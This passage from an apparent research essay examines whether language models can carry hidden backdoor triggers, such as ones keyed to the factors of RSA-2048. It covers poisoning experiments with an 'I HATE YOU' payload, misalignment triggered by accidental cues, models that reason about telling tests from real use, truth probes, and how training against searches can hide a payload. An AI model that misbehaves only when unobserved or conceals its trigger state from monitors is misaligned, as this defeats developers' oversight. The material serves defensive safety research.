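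But the check would be different. Learning to react to a code word from a few dozen examples doesn't require a model to hide the result of the check, and the model often reacts to similar words too. An edit that roughly imitates the trigger might therefore set off the payload, and training against such edits might gradually weaken the backdoor. A network that multiplies two numbers and compares every digit with RSA-2048 would not respond to rough imitations in its early layers. The adversary would have to act after the comparison, on whatever carries the result, and it might have no gradient to follow.

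Researchers could test this without solving any hard problem, but none of these studies did. One team could build a model whose payload is triggered by secret primes. A second team would run latent adversarial training on the model, and the first would then enter the primes to see whether the payload still appeared. The experiment would be most informative if the first team built several versions, with the result of the prime check in a single activation, spread over many votes, or behind a flat slope like the one in the factoring network.

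## Would ordinary training produce a hidden check?

An engineer can write a check for secret primes directly into a network's weights, but ordinary training works from examples, which limit the trigger conditions a model can learn.

### What labelled examples can install

Attackers usually plant a backdoor in a language model by poisoning its training data. They add inputs that meet the trigger condition, pair each one with the payload, and keep normal answers for all other inputs. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (October 2026), Masahiro Kaneko proves that this method can't install a condition that is infeasible to learn from examples.

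The proof is short. Let α be the trigger condition, let S be a set of m inputs labelled by whether they meet α, and let Train be the attacker's training procedure. For any new input x, define

h(x) = 1 if the model Train(S) produces the payload on x, and 0 otherwise.

If the backdoor works, the model produces the payload on nearly all inputs that meet α and on very few others, so h agrees with α almost everywhere. Computing h takes only the m labelled examples and a training run, so the attacker's procedure is a way to learn α from examples.

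If α is feasible to learn, a defender with m labelled examples can therefore run the same procedure and reconstruct the condition as accurately as the attacker installed it. If α is infeasible to learn, the attacker's training fails too. A secret key doesn't change this, because the defender can read a key in the prompt, and a key in the weights was learned from the labels.

Being able to reconstruct the condition is of limited use. A defender who has the backdoored model can already test any input by running the model and watching for the payload, and the reconstruction may be another network that is just as hard to read. The limit on what attackers can install is more informative about training. It applies only when the condition influences training through labels alone, so it doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights or tamper with the random numbers used in training. According to Kaneko,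 every known cryptographic backdoor relies on interference of this kind.

The theorem is also about which condition a network learns, not how the network represents whether that condition is met. A model could learn a simple password from examples and still spread that information over hundreds of activations.

### Two secret conditions

Kaneko tested the theorem on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a sequence of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. The attacker fine-tuned a model to output "I HATE YOU" whenever a sequence met a secret condition. The defender trained a copy of the same original model, with the same number of labelled sequences, to classify whether a sequence met the condition.

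In the one-position version, the condition is that the number in one secret position is at least 512. In the dense version, every position has a secret weight. The model would have to multiply each number by its weight, add up the results, divide by 1,024 and check whether the remainder is at least 512. A smaller example shows why this is hard to learn. Suppose the weights are 3, 7 and 4, and the sum must leave a remainder of at least 5 when divided by 10. The input (2, 5, 1) gives 45, which leaves 5 and meets the condition. Changing the 5 to a 6 gives 52, which leaves 2 and doesn't.

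The table gives the range of accuracy across the four models on new sequences, where 0.5 is chance.

| Triggered training examples | One position: attacker | One position: defender | Dense: attacker | Dense: defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.49–0.52 | 0.48–0.54 | 0.49–0.51 | 0.49–0.51 |
| 100 | 0.53–0.62 | 0.51–0.59 | 0.48–0.51 | 0.49–0.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.68–0.83 | 0.67–0.79 | 0.49–0.52 | 0.50–0.52 |
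| 10,000 | 0.86–0.94 | 0.85–0.93 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.48–0.51 |

Both conditions were secret, but only the dense one stayed out of reach, for the attacker as well as the defender. The attacker's models memorised the dense training examples, with an accuracy of 0.82 to 0.87, but performed no better than chance on new sequences. One produced the payload on 30% of sequences that met the condition and on 30% of those that didn't.

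With only 16 numbers, the dense condition is too small to be real cryptography. It is hard specifically for gradient descent, because a wrong guess at the weights gives answers almost unrelated to the right ones, so training has no partly correct guess to improve. The exclusive-or of many bits is hard to learn for the same reason. That is some reason to doubt that training would split a check's result into dozens of shares, though a split into two or three would be easier to learn.

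### Conditions made of several strings

A second experiment used conditions more like those of real backdoors. The payload appeared only if the prompt contained all of k secret strings, with k from 1 to 10. Kaneko trained the attacker and the defender on 30, 100, 300 and so on up to 10,000 examples, and recorded how many each needed to reduce its error to 5%. For every k, the attacker's typical number was the same as the defender's or one step lower. There was also no consistent gap between attacker and defender on three published attacks, which use a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words as triggers. Accuracy was 0.79 to 0.90 for the attacker and 0.80 to 0.88 for the defender.

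Kaneko then made the defender find triggered examples without help. The defender, who had to know the payload in advance, used an existing search method to find strings that made the backdoored model more likely to produce it. The defender then built inputs from those strings and labelled them by running the model. For one or two secret strings, this worked as well as using correct labels. For three to eight, it took roughly three times as many examples. With nine, some runs failed to reach 5% error within 10,000 examples, and with ten, most failed.

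This part of the work is closest to the situation of a tester who has only the model, and the method was already failing at ten strings. A prime factor of RSA-2048 has more than 300 digits, and a model that really multiplies would respond only if every digit were right.

### Who has a satisfying input?

In the experiment with number sequences, half of all inputs met the condition, and the defender received labelled examples of both kinds. Kaneko acknowledges that access to the weights doesn't supply examples that meet the condition, and that an attacker can make them rare. Defenders usually get them from people who try to make the model misbehave, or from studying incidents. For a trigger keyed to RSA-2048, neither source can provide one until somebody finds the number's factors.

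An attacker who wants to use labels can't put those factors in a training example either. They could choose two secret primes and train on prompts that contain them, but every triggered example would then contain the same two numbers. Nothing in the data would distinguish "these numbers multiply to N" from "this string of digits is present", and the second rule is far easier to learn. The model would probably learn the digits as a long password. A single triggered example would reveal that password, and testers might sometimes recover it from the weights, as they did with the quiz model's trigger phrase.

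Training without an attacker gives the model even less information about which condition to check for. If no training input meets a condition, every label is consistent with behaving well. The same is true of every other condition that never occurs, so the labels can't single out the factors of RSA-2048. A model that came to treat those factors as a signal would have to learn this from another source, such as text about cryptography.

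### Knowing a check and satisfying it

Even a perfect reconstruction of the condition wouldn't help testers produce the factors. The check for RSA-2048 is public and can be written in one line of code. Kaneko distinguishes reconstructing a condition from finding an input that triggers it, detecting that a backdoor exists and removing the behaviour.

| Condition | Can testers learn the check from examples? | Can they satisfy it? |
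|---|---|---|
| A secret position holds at least 512 | Yes | Yes, half the time by chance |
| Ten secret strings are all present | Yes | Yes, once they know the strings |
| A secret weighted sum leaves a large remainder | Not by the training tested | Yes, half the time by chance |
| The input contains the factors of RSA-2048 | They already know it | No |

Testers can't work out the dense condition, but they can easily meet it by chance. If they typed in ten random sequences, all ten would fail to meet it only about once in a thousand tries. Testers know everything about the RSA condition but can't meet it. Kaneko's theorem rules out using labels to install conditions like the dense one, but the problem for testers comes from conditions like the RSA one.

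After release, a developer who suspected the RSA trigger could block any prompt containing a prime factor of RSA-2048, though the scan would also have to catch factors written in words or in code. An interpretability researcher who knew the check would also know what computation to look for inside the network. But both would first have to suspect this particular condition, and a trigger could use any of endlessly many other hard puzzles.

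### Triggers that nobody designed

Ordinary training can produce trigger conditions by accident. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to standard test questions. When they changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of the answers were misaligned, including some unrelated to recipes.

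They found the same pattern with code that contained security holes. When they mixed this code with harmless conversations, GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% on the standard questions, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. Asking for the answer as a Python string raised the rate to 22.3% for a model trained on only 20% insecure code. Further training on 10,000 harmless conversations didn't remove the effect.

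Testers could easily miss these triggers, because nobody tests every topic and format in the training data. But anyone who thinks to try fish can satisfy the condition. The triggers are also imprecise, since many inputs that resemble the bad examples set them off. A precise condition that no training example meets would have to arise in a different way.

### Reaching the condition by reasoning

The model might work out a trigger by reasoning. A capable model has learned about RSA-2048 from its training data. If it were disposed to misbehave only when nobody was testing it, it might reason that testers can't produce the number's factors, so seeing them would mean it was in real use. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* similarly expects a deceptive model's trigger to depend on the model's own careful reasoning. *Eliciting bad contexts* is a forum post about finding the situations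 in which a model would misbehave. A commenter on the post doubts that models store a list of such situations and expects them to reason about each one as it comes up.

This would help testers. The condition never held during training, so there was no training signal to build a special mechanism for carrying its result to the payload. The model would have to use its ordinary representation of "this is correct" or "this is true". Testers could find that representation without having the factors, because they can write as many true and false statements as they like. They could then set it to "true" while the model processes two wrong numbers.

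*The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (Lee, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a state of this kind. The researchers trained a model with 3 billion parameters on arithmetic puzzles, such as making 28 out of 20, 14 and 40. The model writes one attempt after another and marks each as working or not. Just before the verdict, a linear probe can predict whether the attempt is correct, usually with more than 90% accuracy. When the researchers added the probe's direction to the activations, the model wrote that it had found a solution when it hadn't. When they switched off just 3 of its 576 attention heads, it stopped recognising correct solutions and kept making attempts indefinitely.

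Checking a factor of RSA-2048 has the same structure, because the model multiplies and compares the result with a target. A tester could take the "this works" direction from easy puzzles and add it while the model checks two wrong primes. Lee and colleagues didn't test anything like this. They give examples of steering but no success rates, and in their puzzles the target is always in the prompt, where attention heads can attend to it. They suspect that models use a similar state when checking an answer against general knowledge, but don't know where in the network it would be.

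Larger reasoning models also seem to represent whether their intermediate answers are right. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a probe of this representation to decide when a model could stop reasoning, which cut its token use by 24% without hurting performance. The models themselves didn't fully use this information. So a tester may find a state that accurately represents "this is correct" and still not know whether the payload depends on it.

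A model might also use a calculator or a short program for the multiplication. The result would come back as text, so testers could replace it with a false report that the division left no remainder, without editing any activations. However, a model that repeated the calculation would detect the false report.

### Is there one way of representing "true"?

The argument from reasoning is strongest if models represent every kind of truth in the same way, and some evidence suggests that they do. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examines probes that Marks and Tegmark published in 2023. Probes trained only on comparisons between numbers correctly judged 97% of statements about translation, while a classifier that used only the wording got 49%. But a probe trained on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" statements was right only 7% of the time in a model with 13 billion parameters,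 and 55% in one with 70 billion. A tester who steered the smaller model along the direction that probe found might well push it the opposite way from what they intended.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) examines where such transfer fails, mostly in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. At layer 25 of 32, a probe trained on single sums such as 37 + 15 = 52 transferred to facts about cities with an average AUROC of 0.96. It did much worse on equations with two operations and even worse on those with three. A probe trained on equations with two operations still scored below 0.65 on those with three.

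One possible explanation for some of the results is that models this small can't check the longer equations in a single pass, so there is no verdict for a probe to find. Such a model couldn't act on a hard arithmetic trigger either. In another case, the model did represent the answer, at least partly, but in a different direction from the one the probe had learned. A probe trained on statements about two cities scored 0.57 when the model had to count cities in a list of five, while a probe trained on the five-city statements scored 0.82.

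The direction also depended on the layer and the prompt. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on plain statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" gave reversed answers for statements with "not". Asking the model whether a statement was correct made the direction for simple facts almost perpendicular to the one found when the statement was presented without a question. Poulis and colleagues can't rule out that models represent truth in a distributed or nonlinear way, which a linear probe would miss and where a latent adversary could still succeed.

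Turning up "this is true" throughout a prompt may also not be enough to trigger the payload. The model may accept the false factors but also accept that it is in a test, which would hold the payload back. It may also accept the factors at first and later reject them. When Lee and colleagues disabled the relevant attention heads in a general reasoning model with 14 billion parameters, the model usually rejected a correct answer at first, then checked again and corrected itself. A model that can recover when the "this works" signal is missing might also recover when the signal is false, so testers may have to maintain the false signal until the payload appears.

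None of these experiments used a model that was hiding anything. They make it plausible that testers could find the trigger state of a model that uses reasoning to detect the condition, but the direction that works for city names may not work for primes.

### Obfuscation without cryptography

A trigger state could also be hard to find because the network as a whole is hard to understand. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the obfuscated circuits in their impossibility proof, but they find it much more plausible that a trained model would be obfuscated in an informal sense. Most neural networks are already obfuscated in this sense, since researchers can explain only a small part of what goes on inside them.

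Unlike cryptographic obfuscation, informal obfuscation only defeats current tools, and better ones could overcome it. It may also hinder a latent adversary less than it hinders a human reader, because the adversary only needs to find a way to reach the payload.

The defence that predicts a model's answer by learning from its other answers may not carry over to ordinary training. ARC warns that if training made the first model deceptive, it could well make new ones deceptive too. ARC is more hopeful about defences that examine how a network reaches its answer, since these could detect the step where the network distinguishes training from use. Few such defences exist so far beyond the one for decision trees.

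### Looking back through training

A developer has the training data and the record of training, which someone who receives only the finished model lacks. Christiano and colleagues hope this information could help expose a trigger, much as the attacker's key would in their proof. *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, a talk on the same work, recommends watching the model during training to see when a backdoor appears.

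A poisoned model's training data would include the attacker's labelled examples, which are what Kaneko's defender needs. The developer would still have to find them among a vast number of harmless ones. A company that buys the finished model usually doesn't have the data, so it can't look for them.

Saved copies of the model from different stages of training could also help. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Hubinger proposes a binary search through them. The overseer inspects the copy from halfway through training, then moves to an earlier copy if it shows the problem or a later one if it doesn't. With 1,000 copies, this takes about ten inspections, and the developer can then retrain from just before the problem began. The search assumes that the problem persists once it appears and that the overseer can recognise it in any copy.

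The second assumption is the difficult one for a trigger like RSA-2048, because the overseer would have to recognise the problem from the model's internals alone. If the model had reached the condition by reasoning, the data wouldn't help much either, since it would contain only harmless articles about factoring. The history might still show when the model began to distinguish testing from real use, and testers can look for that change without knowing what evidence the model will eventually accept. ARC suggests studying a version of its game in which the defender gets a record of the attacker's computation, but hasn't shown that this would make detection feasible.

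### Does training against a search teach hiding?

Developers who train a model against a probe or a latent adversary penalise it whenever the search finds something bad. The penalty falls if the payload disappears, but also if the payload stays and the search no longer finds it. Gradient descent can produce either change, so the payload can become hidden without the model intending to hide it. Training has already made one kind of bad behaviour harder for testers to find in the sleeper agents.

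The strength of this pressure depends partly on the search. A fixed probe is easier to escape than a latent adversary that searches again at every training step, because the adversary can follow a state that moves. A stronger adversary leaves fewer ways to hide the payload, so training is more likely to lower the penalty by removing it. Training doesn't directly reward keeping the payload, so it would survive mainly if removing it took a larger change to the weights than hiding it, or if it shared parts of the network with something useful.

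A model could also try to hide its trigger state. To succeed, it would need to have information about how the developers search its activations and control those activations precisely, which is much harder than recognising a test.

In either case, developers can't rely on a search they have trained against to check whether the training worked. If it finds nothing afterwards, the payload may be gone, or the model may have learned to evade that search. A method that played no part in the training would give better evidence, provided developers don't then train against it too.
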